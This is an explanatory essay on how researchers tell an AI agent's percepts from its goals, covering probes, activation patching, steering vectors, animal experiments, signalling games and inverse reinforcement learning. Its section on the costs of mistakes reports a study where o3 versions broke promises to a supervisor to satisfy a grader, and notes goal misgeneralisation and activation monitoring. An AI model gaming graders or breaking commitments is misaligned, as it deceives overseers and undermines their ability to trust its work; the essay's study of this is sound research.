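# Telling what an AI agent perceives from what it pursues in its internal representations

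## What are percepts, goals, values and plans inside a trained agent?

An AI agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Most agents today run on neural networks, which acquire their behaviour through training, so researchers can't tell from the code what an agent perceives or what it is trying to bring about. They look for both in the network's internal states. A state that tracks the surroundings is called a percept, or a belief if it may be mistaken. Other states are called goals, values, preferences or plans. The two groups are easy to confuse, and psychologists had the same problem with animals long before anyone trained a neural network.

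A mouse in a maze comes to a junction and turns left. It may have seen cheese on the left, which explains the turn only if the mouse also wants cheese. It may want to go left whatever lies there. Or it may be repeating, out of habit, a turn that was rewarded before. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes the standard way to distinguish some of these possibilities in rats. The experimenter always starts the rat from the same arm of a cross-shaped maze and always puts the food in the same place. Rats that have learned the place and rats that have learned the turn behave identically until the experimenter starts them from the opposite arm.

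Kosaki, Pearce and McGregor (2018), in *The response strategy and the place strategy in a plus‐maze*, tested what motivated each choice. After an hour with their ordinary diet, 14 of the 24 rats ran from the new start to the food's old place and 10 repeated the old turn. After an hour of eating the reward pellets, which made the pellets less attractive, only 6 of the same rats ran to the place and 18 repeated the turn. Going to the place apparently depended on how much the rat valued the food at that moment, while repeating the turn did not. *A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* reports data in which rats also shifted towards the repeated turn with practice, between tests on days 8 and 16, so one animal can make the same left turn for different reasons in different weeks.

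### From picture to action

Now suppose a neural network controls the mouse and receives a picture of the maze from above, as a grid of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the sums through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The resulting numbers are called activations. In an image-processing network, they form grids called channels, whose positions correspond to regions of the picture, so a channel's activations might be high where the cheese is and low elsewhere. The last layer scores each possible move. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, the program uses these to pick a move at random, and the network receives a new picture of the maze.

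Reinforcement learning sets the weights. The designer writes a rule for reward, the score that the agent gets during training: say 1 point for reaching the cheese and 0 for every other step. At first the weights are random and the mouse wanders. The training algorithm compares the reward that followed each move with the reward it had expected, and adjusts the weights to make better-than-expected moves more likely. In a common family of methods the adjustment is proportional to

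A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to move a in situation s, ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that raises this probability fastest, and A is the reward obtained minus the reward expected. When A is negative, the update makes the move less likely.

Reward appears in this formula only as part of a multiplier. In the ordinary set-up, the network never receives it as an input, and after training the designer can delete the reward rule without changing the agent's behaviour. Reward strengthens the computations that happened to precede it. If the cheese was in the left arm of every training maze, a computation that amounts to "go left" led to as much reward as one that locates cheese. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for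 collecting a coin but learned to run to the right through the level instead. This is called goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit, in new situations, of something other than what the designers intended.

### Reward, value, goal, preference and plan

The mouse is back at the junction, and the cheese is five moves away down the left arm. The reward is the 1 point that the training program will give the mouse for reaching the cheese.

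Value is the reward that the agent can expect from its present state onwards:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

E is the average over possible outcomes, r₁ is the reward after the next move, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the mouse goes straight to the cheese, the value is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, at the junction and 1 when the mouse is one move from the cheese. Many training methods give the network a second output, called a value head, that learns to predict this number, because the algorithm compares expected reward with actual reward. A value estimate is a prediction, so an observer with no interest in the cheese could make the same one.

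The goal is what the agent's processing steers towards, such that changing it changes which outcomes the agent brings about in the same scene. If an experimenter alters something inside the network, leaving the walls, the cheese and the mouse where they are, and the mouse now heads for the exit by whatever route is open, its goal has changed. If the experimenter instead moves the cheese to the right arm and the mouse follows it, a percept has changed but the goal has not. Reinforcement learning textbooks call the reward function the agent's goal. That describes the task the designer set, and the coin example shows that a trained agent may pursue something else. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, separate goals from desires, which may have no effect on behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational. For them, the hallmark of a goal is perhaps that it combines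 flexibly with new knowledge, which the rats' prefeeding test was designed to detect.

A preference is a ranking of options that shows in the agent's choices. If we swap cheese and bread between two arms of the maze from run to run, and the mouse ends up at the cheese nine times in ten, it prefers cheese to bread, whatever internal state produces the choice. Abel and Ho treat rewards and values as a notation for preferences of this kind, in their case preferences over whole ways of behaving. Multiplying every reward by ten changes the values but not the ranking. A reading of 4.3 on a value head is therefore informative only when compared with readings for other states.

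A plan is an internal state that specifies future actions before the agent takes them, such as "left at the junction, then straight on". If the experimenter blocks the left corridor, a planning mouse needs a new plan for the same goal. A mouse may also reach the cheese without a plan, by choosing one move at a time.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a network that receives text and produces more text. It acts as an agent when a surrounding program lets its output trigger actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the program that does this for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The program assembles a prompt and converts it into tokens, whole numbers that each index an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces new tokens, which the program turns back into text. That text may be an answer to the user or a request for a tool call, such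 as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If it is a tool call, the program runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

Before the user types anything, that prompt holds general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a list of the folders the agent may write to, and the name of the current folder. Then comes the request, for instance to add an architecture diagram to a file. The network receives both the task and the information about its surroundings as tokens in one sequence, and it has to register the request before it can act on it. So a language model usually gets its goal by perceiving it. An internal state that tracks "the user wants a diagram" is at first a percept about the user. The same network would form a similar state if it read a stranger's request in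 a log file, but it should not act on that request.

Plans, too, can exist both as text and as activations. Codex includes a tool that the model uses to write and update a task plan, which it then reads back as text. A plan in the sense above is a state of the activations, which may or may not match the written plan.

An agent's aims can come from its training as well as its prompt. Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning, with an automated grader scoring the output, and this can leave tendencies in the weights that are not in any instruction.

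### Reading activations and changing them

Researchers often call what they find inside a network "features", but the word is ambiguous. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that it sometimes means a part of the network and sometimes the thing in the world that this part responds to. Philosophers call the internal part the vehicle and what it stands for the content. When researchers speak of "cheese channels" in a maze-solving network, they name the content, cheese, but don't specify whether the network uses the channels to locate cheese or to pursue it.

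Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish information a system could use from information it does use, and this distinction applies to every method below. An internal state can carry task-relevant information in a format that later stages could easily read, and the system may still not use it. For example, a rat's brain might hold a clear record of the texture of the maze walls that doesn't affect where the rat goes.

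A probe is a small model, often just a weighted sum, trained to read a chosen quantity from activations. For the mouse, a researcher would record activations on thousands of mazes, label each maze by where the cheese lies, fit the probe on some and test it on the rest. Success shows that the information is readable but, as Baker and colleagues stress, cannot show that the network uses it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) examines models that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which of four tasks a model was on with 71.9% accuracy, where guessing would get about a quarter right. Yet when the researchers replaced 2% of the activation space with values from another task, the model went on executing its original one. The transplant therefore gave no evidence that the readable part controls which goal the model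 pursues. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes newer methods in which a second model learns to answer questions about the first one's activations. Like probe results, these answers cannot show that the first model uses the information.

In *ablation*, the researcher overwrites some activations with zeros, or with their average over many inputs, and checks which behaviours fail. If the mouse can no longer reach the cheese, the activations were necessary for that behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) notes that ablation disrupts a model if the activations matter for any part of the task, so the test can't distinguish activations that help the mouse see walls from activations that have to do with cheese.

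*Activation patching* replaces activations in one run with those from a run on another input, chosen to differ in one respect. Suppose two mazes differ only in whether the cheese is on the left or the right. Copying activations from the cheese-right run into the cheese-left run shows which ones are necessary for the left turn, because the turn fails without them. Copying from the cheese-left run into the cheese-right run shows which are sufficient to produce the left turn. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that these two directions can give different answers. Some networks contain backup components that take over when the usual one fails, so a part the network normally relies on can seem dispensable. In one study, the backup made up for about 70% of the loss.

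They also point out that patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. If the mouse is after cheese in both mazes, whatever makes it pursue cheese may have the same activations in both runs. In that case, swapping them changes nothing, and the experiment would find the percept of where the cheese is but miss the goal.

A successful patch can also be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a patched direction can combine two unrelated components. One tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output. The other is normally inactive but can affect the output. The patch then changes the answer through a pathway the network wasn't using.

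A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to or subtract from a network's activations to change its behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one way to make a steering vector, which is to subtract the network's activations on one kind of text from its activations on the opposite kind, such as negative from positive. If adding the vector reliably produces a behaviour, the vector is sufficient to cause that behaviour under the conditions tested, but this doesn't show what the vector altered. A mouse that turns left after steering may have a new goal, or it may falsely believe that there is cheese on the left.

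*Sparse autoencoders.* The methods so far need a researcher who already knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large dictionary of directions, D, and approximates each set of activations h as b + Dz, where b is a constant and z is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. Training penalises both the error ‖h − b − Dz‖² and the number or size of the coefficients. Researchers then name each direction, or feature, by looking at which inputs make its coefficient large. At best, this gives them a set of readable candidates. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that in several tested settings, networks with randomised weights got interpretability scores similar to those of trained ones, so even the names should be treated with caution. Using sentiment as an example, the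 survey separates three claims about a feature that each need their own test: that it predicts the sentiment of a text, that editing it steers the sentiment of the output, and that the model itself relies on it when judging sentiment.

The results of all these interventions hold only for the inputs researchers tested, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) includes this condition in its account of what the interventions test. The results also depend on assumptions that papers often leave unstated. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists several, including that the patched components account for every causal pathway.

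### What a mistake costs

Suppose an overseer monitors a language model's activations for signs of bad aims. To summarise a fraudster's email, the model has to represent the fraud, including what the fraudster wants. If the overseer mistakes that representation for the model's own goal, they will raise a false alarm, and they will raise another whenever the model reads about crime or about AI systems that deceive people. After enough false alarms, the overseer may well start to ignore the monitor.

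The opposite mistake is to classify a goal as knowledge. A capable model can know that a grader will score its work, and this knowledge is harmless if the model does not act on it. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether versions of OpenAI's o3 model did. A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves the same as one that pursues what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They therefore trained copies of the same model on two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty; in the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership valued finishing the task. They then gave the copies coding work that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

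A version from late in a training run without safety training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experiment changed what the model believed about the grader, so the size of the change in behaviour shows how much those beliefs guided it. It does not show whether the model sought the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, and both would count as reward-seeking in the researchers' sense. An overseer who found a state tracking the grader in the late version and classified it as background knowledge would have missed something that largely decided whether the model kept the promise. Højmark and colleagues add that such a model may also score well on alignment tests, since those have graders too, and that training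 against its bad behaviour may only teach it more about what graders reward.

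## What would make an internal state a goal rather than a percept?

Philosophers usually separate beliefs from desires by asking what should change when the state and the world disagree. In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. Suppose "butter" is on both the list and the record, but the man bought margarine. The detective should correct his record, but the shopper should leave his list alone and go back for the butter. John Searle later built this contrast into a general account of *direction of fit*, in which a person should revise a belief that doesn't match the world but change the world to match a desire.

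"Should" is hard to apply to a neural network, because nobody has specified what each of its internal states is supposed to do. In 1987, Michael Smith instead distinguished beliefs from desires by how they tend to behave. A belief that the left arm holds cheese tends to disappear when the mouse sees that the arm is empty, while a desire for cheese tends to persist when the mouse finds none in reach, and disposes it to look elsewhere. An experimenter can look for this pattern, but it has exceptions, since people sometimes cling to comforting beliefs or lose interest in things they can't have. Persistence alone also isn't enough to make a state a goal, because an unused record of the maze walls would survive the sight of an empty arm too.

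### Chalmers's case for logging attitudes

Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing or desiring that it is hot outside. Finding the active concepts is not enough, since "kill" and "humans" would both be active whether the system represented "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". An overseer also needs to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that represents a war may believe that one has broken out or may have it as a goal.

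Chalmers would like researchers to build a *thought logger*, a program that lists a system's attitudes over time. His toy log for a chess player contains the goal of winning, the judgement (with 80% confidence) that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He doesn't think this requires settling whether AI systems have minds. In his loose sense of the terms, even a thermostat represents that the room is at 60 degrees and has the goal of reaching 70.

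Most of the theories he surveys explain what a state represents by appealing to information, use, or both. A state represents cats on the information approach if it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions, and on the use approach if it drives processing and behaviour directed at cats. Desire is defined by use. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true. Desires therefore depend on beliefs in this definition, and different combinations of beliefs and desires can fit the same choices.

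Chalmers thinks existing methods mostly identify concepts and beliefs rather than goals. Researchers have used *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching, to find where a language model stores the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but they have not extended it to goals. Probes need labelled examples, which a researcher studying a network that plays the board game Othello can get by looking at the board, but there is no similar independent record of a network's goals. Sparse autoencoders find features with names such as "sycophancy", but a model can flatter people without representing flattery or having it as a goal. A model's written reasoning often mentions goals, but it can misreport the processing that produced the answer and leaves much of it out.

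Chalmers counts it as some evidence that a unit represents cats if amplifying the unit makes a system seek out cats. As with steering vectors, this does not show whether the system now wants cats or falsely believes that one is nearby.

### Signals that report and signals that command

The difference between reporting and commanding can be stated exactly using *signalling games*, which David Lewis introduced in 1969. A sender sees which of two equally likely states holds and sends one of two messages to a receiver, who sees only the message and chooses one of two acts. Both earn a point if the act suits the state. Suppose they settle into a pattern where state 1 leads to message 1 and then act 1, and state 2 leads to message 2 and then act 2. Message 1 could then mean "state 1 holds" or "do act 1". According to Huttegger (2007), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*,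 it refers to the pair of state 1 and act 1, because the game has too little structure to favour either reading.

Following a suggestion of Lewis's, Huttegger adds a choice about who deliberates. In state 1, the players earn the point only if the sender deliberates and the receiver acts at once, so message 1 is an imperative. In state 2, they earn it only if the sender passes the message on without deliberating and the receiver works out what to do, so message 2 is an indicative. Vervet monkeys may have both kinds of message. Monkeys that hear the leopard call usually climb a tree at once, while those that hear the snake call stand on their hind legs and look around, and must then decide what to do.

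*Marking Indicatives and Imperatives* (Chen, 2025) reports Kevin Zollman's objection that each message in Huttegger's game still fixes both the state and the act, while an indicative should fix only the state and an imperative only the act. In Zollman's game, one sender signals to two receivers, who must perform different acts, and the state determines who does which. The sender can either send both receivers the same message, which identifies the state and leaves each to do its part, or send them different messages that each identify an act.

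Mutual information puts numbers on this:

I(M; S) = H(S) − H(S | M)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the state before the message, and H(S | M) is the uncertainty left after it. For two equally likely states, H(S) is 1 bit. Replacing S with A gives the information about the act. In Lewis's game, each message carries 1 bit about the state and 1 bit about the act. When Zollman's sender identifies the state, a message carries 1 bit about the state and, averaged over the two receivers, 0 bits about the act. When the sender identifies the act, these values are 0 bits and 1 bit.

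Martínez and Klein (2016), in *Pain signals are predominantly imperative*, applied such games to signals inside a single organism. Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, state the resulting rule that a state is indicative if it is more informative about the world than about behaviour, imperative if it is more informative about behaviour, and both if it is equally informative about the two. They treat this as a fallible guide and pair it with another, that states close to sensory intake tend to be indicative and states close to behaviour tend to be imperative.

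The mouse stands at a junction with cheese in one arm and water in the other, and the experimenter swaps them at random. It goes to the cheese when hungry and to the water when thirsty. If the mouse is always hungry, an internal signal for "cheese on the left" and one for "turn left" each carry 1 bit about the scene and 1 bit about the turn, so the measure can't separate them. If it is hungry on 90% of runs and thirsty on the rest, the cheese signal carries 1 bit about the scene and 0.53 bits about the turn, and the turning signal carries the reverse. At 50%, the cheese signal carries 1 bit about the scene and none about the turn, and the turning signal again carries the reverse.

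The signal for "get cheese" scores 0 on both counts at 50%. Knowing that the mouse wants cheese doesn't help an observer predict which way it will turn unless the observer also knows where the cheese is, in which case they can predict the turn with certainty. So the measure separates percepts from commands but can miss goals altogether. To find a goal, an experimenter has to hold the scene fixed and test how much the signal improves predictions of the turn. The signal must also influence the turn. *Signals that make a difference* argues that signals can help explain how they arose only if they affect acts as well as carry information about them.

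Pleasure is a harder case for the rule. Martínez and Barlassina cite a 1976 study by Mower in which people found the same temperature pleasant or unpleasant depending on whether their bodies were cold or hot. A pleasantness rating therefore carries almost no information about the external temperature alone. They conclude that pleasure is a command, roughly "get more of this". Peter Carruthers holds that pleasure describes something as good for the animal, so on his view the pleasantness could describe the inner and outer temperatures in combination. Martínez and Barlassina object that it would then represent something oddly disjunctive, either a cold body in warm surroundings or a hot body in cool ones. This objection seems too quick, since "brings body temperature back towards normal" covers both cases without an "or". A state can carry little information about each input separately and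 still describe how they combine.

In Chen's game, a message has two parts. One identifies a fact, and the other marks whether that fact settles what to do or the receiver must look at something else first. "The door is closed" and "close the door" share a content in a similar way, and a network might have a pattern for cheese and a separate marker for "to be obtained". But Chen accepts that the marker could also be read as another description of the world, so finding a separable marker wouldn't show that it made the content a goal.

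### The salt-deprived rats

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports an experiment on rats that varied the aim with salt, much as hunger and thirst do in the example above. In the rats' chamber, a metal lever sometimes came out of the wall with a sound, and a tube then delivered a solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever preceded sugar water, and a third preceded nothing. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

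After at least 50 such pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain signals of sodium deficiency, a condition laboratory rats almost never experience. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any solution. The rats approached the salt lever on its first appearance, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. The salt solution had always tasted disgusting to them, so they could not have learned from experience that it was now worth having. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever hardly changed and they still ignored the third lever, which rules out a general increase in excitement. Several days later, with their sodium back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted the solution again.

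The lever and the sound stayed the same, and so, presumably, did the expectation of salt. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, proposes that the learned part of the rat's brain makes the same prediction, "salt is coming", in both conditions, and that innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem respond to it differently when the body lacks sodium. Robinson and Berridge did not record the prediction itself, but in separate groups of rats they counted neurons containing Fos, a protein that marks recent activity. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, the count rose by about 1,700% over normal when sodium-depleted rats saw the salt lever. Depletion without the lever produced smaller rises in fewer regions. Such a count can show that the combination of depletion and lever affects activity in a region, but not which cells tracked the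 lever, the need for salt or the worth of the salt.

Byrnes contrasts this with experiments by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned that a lever gave sugar water and a chain gave food pellets. When the researchers tested them thirsty, with the lever and chain disconnected, the rats pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain. Only rats that had earlier drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. One explanation Byrnes offers is delay, since the salt arrived as the lever withdrew, whereas the sugar water came several steps after the press. Whatever the reason, an animal can have a new need and the relevant knowledge and still not combine them, so if its behaviour stays the same when its aim changes, that is weak evidence that it has no goal.

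### A two-by-two test

The rats suggest a test for a single unit in a network, which is to record its activation while the scene varies and the aim stays fixed, then while the aim varies and the scene stays fixed. In this example, the left arm of the mouse's maze ends two moves from the junction and the right arm ends five moves from it. Reaching whatever the mouse currently seeks earns 1 point, with the same discount of 0.9 as earlier. The activations below are invented.

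| Unit | Hungry, cheese left | Hungry, cheese right | Thirsty, cheese left | Thirsty, cheese right | Effect of holding the unit at its first value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percept: cheese is on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Hungry mouse always goes left, thirsty mouse always right |
| Goal: get cheese | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Mouse goes to the cheese wherever it is, even when thirsty |
| Value: expected reward | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.90 | None, unless later stages use the estimate |
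| Command: turn left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Mouse always goes left |

The percept changes only with the scene, and the goal changes only with the aim. The value unit changes with both, because water is near exactly when cheese is far. The command also changes with both, and it rises and falls with the value unit across these four conditions. Lengthening the left arm to five moves distinguishes them, because the value for that arm drops to 0.66 while the command to turn left stays at 1.

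The recordings alone aren't enough to identify the goal, because a unit that merely registered hunger, and that nothing later in the network used, would produce the same row of numbers. The last column is therefore needed, and so is more than one scene. Suppose that the mouse is hungry, with the cheese on the left and the water on the right. Switching off either the percept unit or the goal unit makes the mouse turn right, in the first case because it now takes the cheese to be there, and in the second because it now wants the water. To tell the two units apart, the experimenter keeps the unit off and swaps the cheese and water. If the percept unit is off, the mouse turns right again and reaches the cheese, but if the goal unit is off, it turns left and reaches the water.

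Chalmers's thermostat works the same way. In a room at 70 degrees with the dial at 70, the heating is off. Turning the dial to 80 switches it on, and so does jamming the thermometer at 60. The heating then stops when the room reaches 80 if the dial was turned, but never stops if the thermometer is jammed. An experimenter who watched only the first minute couldn't tell a change of goal from a false reading.

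A value signal can pass the first half of the test and still show little influence on behavior in the second. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that dopamine neurons' responses to the taste of salt depend on the animal's sodium balance, as expected of a value unit. Yet blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce the appetite for salt. The appetite may depend on dopamine elsewhere, but the signal in that region wasn't necessary for it.

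Two conditions are hard to meet in practice. First, the experimenter must be able to change the aim without changing anything else. This is difficult because hunger and written instructions both reach the agent as inputs, though the resulting state can still be called a goal if it has the effect described in the last column. Second, the agent must have more than one aim. If training only ever rewarded cheese, the pursuit of cheese may be built into the weights that connect "cheese on the left" to "turn left", much as Byrnes places the value of salt in innate circuits. The mouse would then pursue cheese even though no unit had the pattern in the goal row.

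### States that describe and direct at once

The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in 1995 that many simple representations have both directions of fit. She called them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle books. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call means both "there is food here" and "come and eat", and a chick needs no separate desire to get from the fact to the action. Every signal in Lewis's simple game works this way. Millikan thought that purely descriptive and purely directive states came later, in creatures that can store a fact before they have a use for it and combine it with different aims.

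If a network contains a pushmi-pullyu state, the test will give a mixed result. A pushmi-pullyu unit for cheese on the left would have the percept's row of activations, 1, 0, 1, 0, because it tracks the cheese whatever the mouse needs. But holding it at 1 would send the mouse left whether it was hungry or thirsty, as a command does. Insisting on a single label would be a mistake. Researchers could reasonably report that the unit both describes the scene and directs the turn, and that they found no separate goal between the two. One reason to care whether there is a separate goal, given by Abel and Ho, is that goals can be combined. A rat that wants a big cheese and two small ones can work out a route that collects all three. If it instead averages two ready-made routes, each collecting one of the small cheeses, it may go straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones.

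Active inference, a theory that Karl Friston and others developed, goes further and writes preferences in the same format as beliefs. The agent has a model that assigns probabilities to what it will observe, and preferred observations are those with high prior probability. It chooses the plan π with the lowest expected free energy, which in one common form is

G(π) = −E[ln P(o | C)] − expected information gain

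Here o is an observation the plan may lead to, E averages over such observations, and C stands for the agent's preferences. Suppose the mouse's prior probability of ending up with cheese is 0.9, and without it 0.1. Leaving information gain aside, a plan sure to reach the cheese scores −ln 0.9, or 0.11, and one sure to miss it scores −ln 0.1, or 2.30. The mouse takes the plan with the lower score. The formula thus represents the mouse's desire for cheese as a high prior probability of observing it.

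So a researcher could not identify a goal by its format, and a probability of cheese found by a probe could be either a forecast or a preference. The two-by-two test still works in this version of the theory, because the agent stores its preferred observations separately from its estimate of the present scene. Seeing an empty arm changes the estimate but leaves the preference at 0.9. Changing the preference to water sends the mouse to wherever the water is.

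The theory's account of movement makes goals harder to tell from percepts. To raise an arm, the agent predicts the sensations of a raised arm, which at first don't match what it feels. It can remove the mismatch by revising the prediction, as with a belief, or by moving the arm, as with a desire. Which of these happens depends on how much weight the agent gives its senses at that moment. The same internal state could therefore act as a percept in one run and as a goal in the next, with no change in its content. An experimenter who accepted this account would have to measure the weighting along with the state, and any label would apply only to the weighting used in the test.

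## Can behaviour or trained weights settle which it is?

The two-by-two test requires access to the agent's internal states. Behaviour is easier to observe, but it depends on both what the agent believes and what it aims for, and a difference in one can exactly cancel a difference in the other.

Suppose there is food behind one of two doors and the mouse can open only one. In decision theory, each door has a probability that the food is there and a *utility*, a number for how much the mouse values finding it there. The mouse opens the door with the higher expected utility, which is the product of the two. One mouse gives each door a probability of 1/2 but has a utility of 2 for food on the left and 1 for food on the right, perhaps because the left room is warmer. Its expected utilities are 1 and 0.5. A second mouse doesn't care which room the food is in and has a utility of 1.5 for either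 door, but it gives the left door a probability of 2/3 and the right door 1/3. Its expected utilities are also 1 and 0.5.

Offering different amounts of food doesn't tell the mice apart. If utility grows in proportion to the number of pellets, both switch to the right door once it offers more than twice as many as the left. A clue to the food's location doesn't help either. If both mice notice a smell that is three times as likely when the food is on the right, the first mouse's expected utilities become 0.5 for the left door and 0.75 for the right, and the second's become 0.6 and 0.9, so both prefer the right door by the same ratio. Their preferences differ if the experimenter shows them that a fair coin decides where the food goes, since the first mouse still prefers the left door and the second becomes indifferent. But this works only if the experimenter can assume the mice believe the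 coin is fair.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to look for precise definitions of beliefs and goals. It suggests that the two might require different mathematics, because beliefs are judged by whether they are true and goals by whether they are good. The formula for expected utility, however, represents both simply as numbers and multiplies them together.

### Bets on an illness

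Economists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*, meaning utility that depends on which state of the world holds. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the general rule. An observer can replace an agent's probabilities μ(s) with any others, μ̃(s), as long as none are zero, and keep every choice the same by multiplying the utilities in each state by μ(s)/μ̃(s). For the left door this factor is (1/2)/(2/3), or 3/4, so the utility of 2 becomes 1.5. For the right door it is 3/2, so the utility of 1 also becomes 1.5.

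In Tsakas's example, a man is paralysed by an illness and his wife values money more if he recovers. Her bets on his recovery therefore reflect both how likely she thinks it is and how much she would enjoy the winnings. The usual solution is to assume that utility doesn't depend on the state, but for our mice this would give a probability of 2/3 in both cases, which is wrong for the first. Leonard Savage, whose theory relied on the assumption, admitted to Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but kept the assumption for lack of a better approach.

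Tsakas's own solution is to ask the wife to bet on which treatment her husband received in a drug trial, where he has a 50% chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Once she knows whether he recovered, she doesn't care which he got, so her bets about the drug, given each outcome, are free of the problem. Suppose these bets show that she puts the chance he had the drug at 3/4 if he recovers and 1/3 if he doesn't. Only one pair of beliefs fits, a 60% chance of recovery with the drug and 20% with the placebo. The 20% is what she believed before the trial. The method still needs an assumption about what she cares about, but a more plausible one than before.

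Researchers disagree about how much an agent's choices can reveal about its beliefs and utilities. Baccelli (2017), in *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, argues that any complete way of separating the two needs preferences that go beyond choices. Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, proves that choices often identify both if the agent departs from expected utility in certain ways. An observer could use that result only if they knew which theory of choice the agent follows.

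### Different rewards, same route

*Inverse reinforcement learning* uses an agent's behaviour to estimate the reward the agent is maximising, where "reward" means whatever the agent pursues, not the score it received in training. Rawat and Rust describe what they believe is the largest published application in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. An inferred reward can therefore be useful even though other rewards also fit the behaviour.

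One family of alternatives always fits. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ with

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount. Over a whole run, the Φ added after one move cancels the Φ subtracted at the next, and only −Φ of the starting state is left. Every course of action from that state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best one stays the best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, and called the practice of adding such terms *reward shaping*. They also proved that any other change, apart from rescaling the rewards, can alter the best behaviour in some environment.

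A mouse at a junction can reach a small cheese worth 1 point in one move to the left, or a large one worth 2 points in six moves to the right. With γ at 0.9, the large cheese is worth 2 × 0.9⁵, or 1.18, at the junction, so the mouse goes right. If Φ is the value of each square, and 0 once the mouse has eaten, then under the shaped reward every move towards the large cheese earns 0, including the one that reaches it, while taking the small cheese earns 1 − 1.18, or −0.18. A mouse that maximises this reward also goes right, but only to avoid a penalty for leaving the route, because it gains nothing from eating. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that no amount of data from one environment removes this ambiguity.

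A change in circumstances can settle which it is. If both mice become impatient and γ falls to 0.5, the large cheese is worth only 0.06 at the junction, so the first mouse turns left. The second still goes right, since 0 is better than −0.18. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that two suitably different environments or discount rates are typically enough to identify the reward, up to a constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that when an experimenter can choose the environments, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into moves.

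### Planner and reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns any reward function into a policy (a rule that gives a move for every situation). The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer knows the whole policy and ask whether the observer can split it into p and R.

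Far too many combinations of reward function and planner fit an agent's behaviour for behaviour alone to show which is right. Any reward function fits if the planner ignores it and always outputs the observed policy. A mouse that always reaches the cheese may want cheese and plan well, or it may hate cheese and always choose the move it considers worst. It may also want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or its only reward may be for making whichever move it makes.

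Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out most of these pairs, though we would normally reject them as contrived. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest program that outputs both. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any such program into a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The fixed-routine pair consists of the policy and a few extra instructions, so it is close to the minimum. The cheese-hating pair only adds a minus sign to the planner and another to the reward, so it is about as simple as the cheese-loving one.

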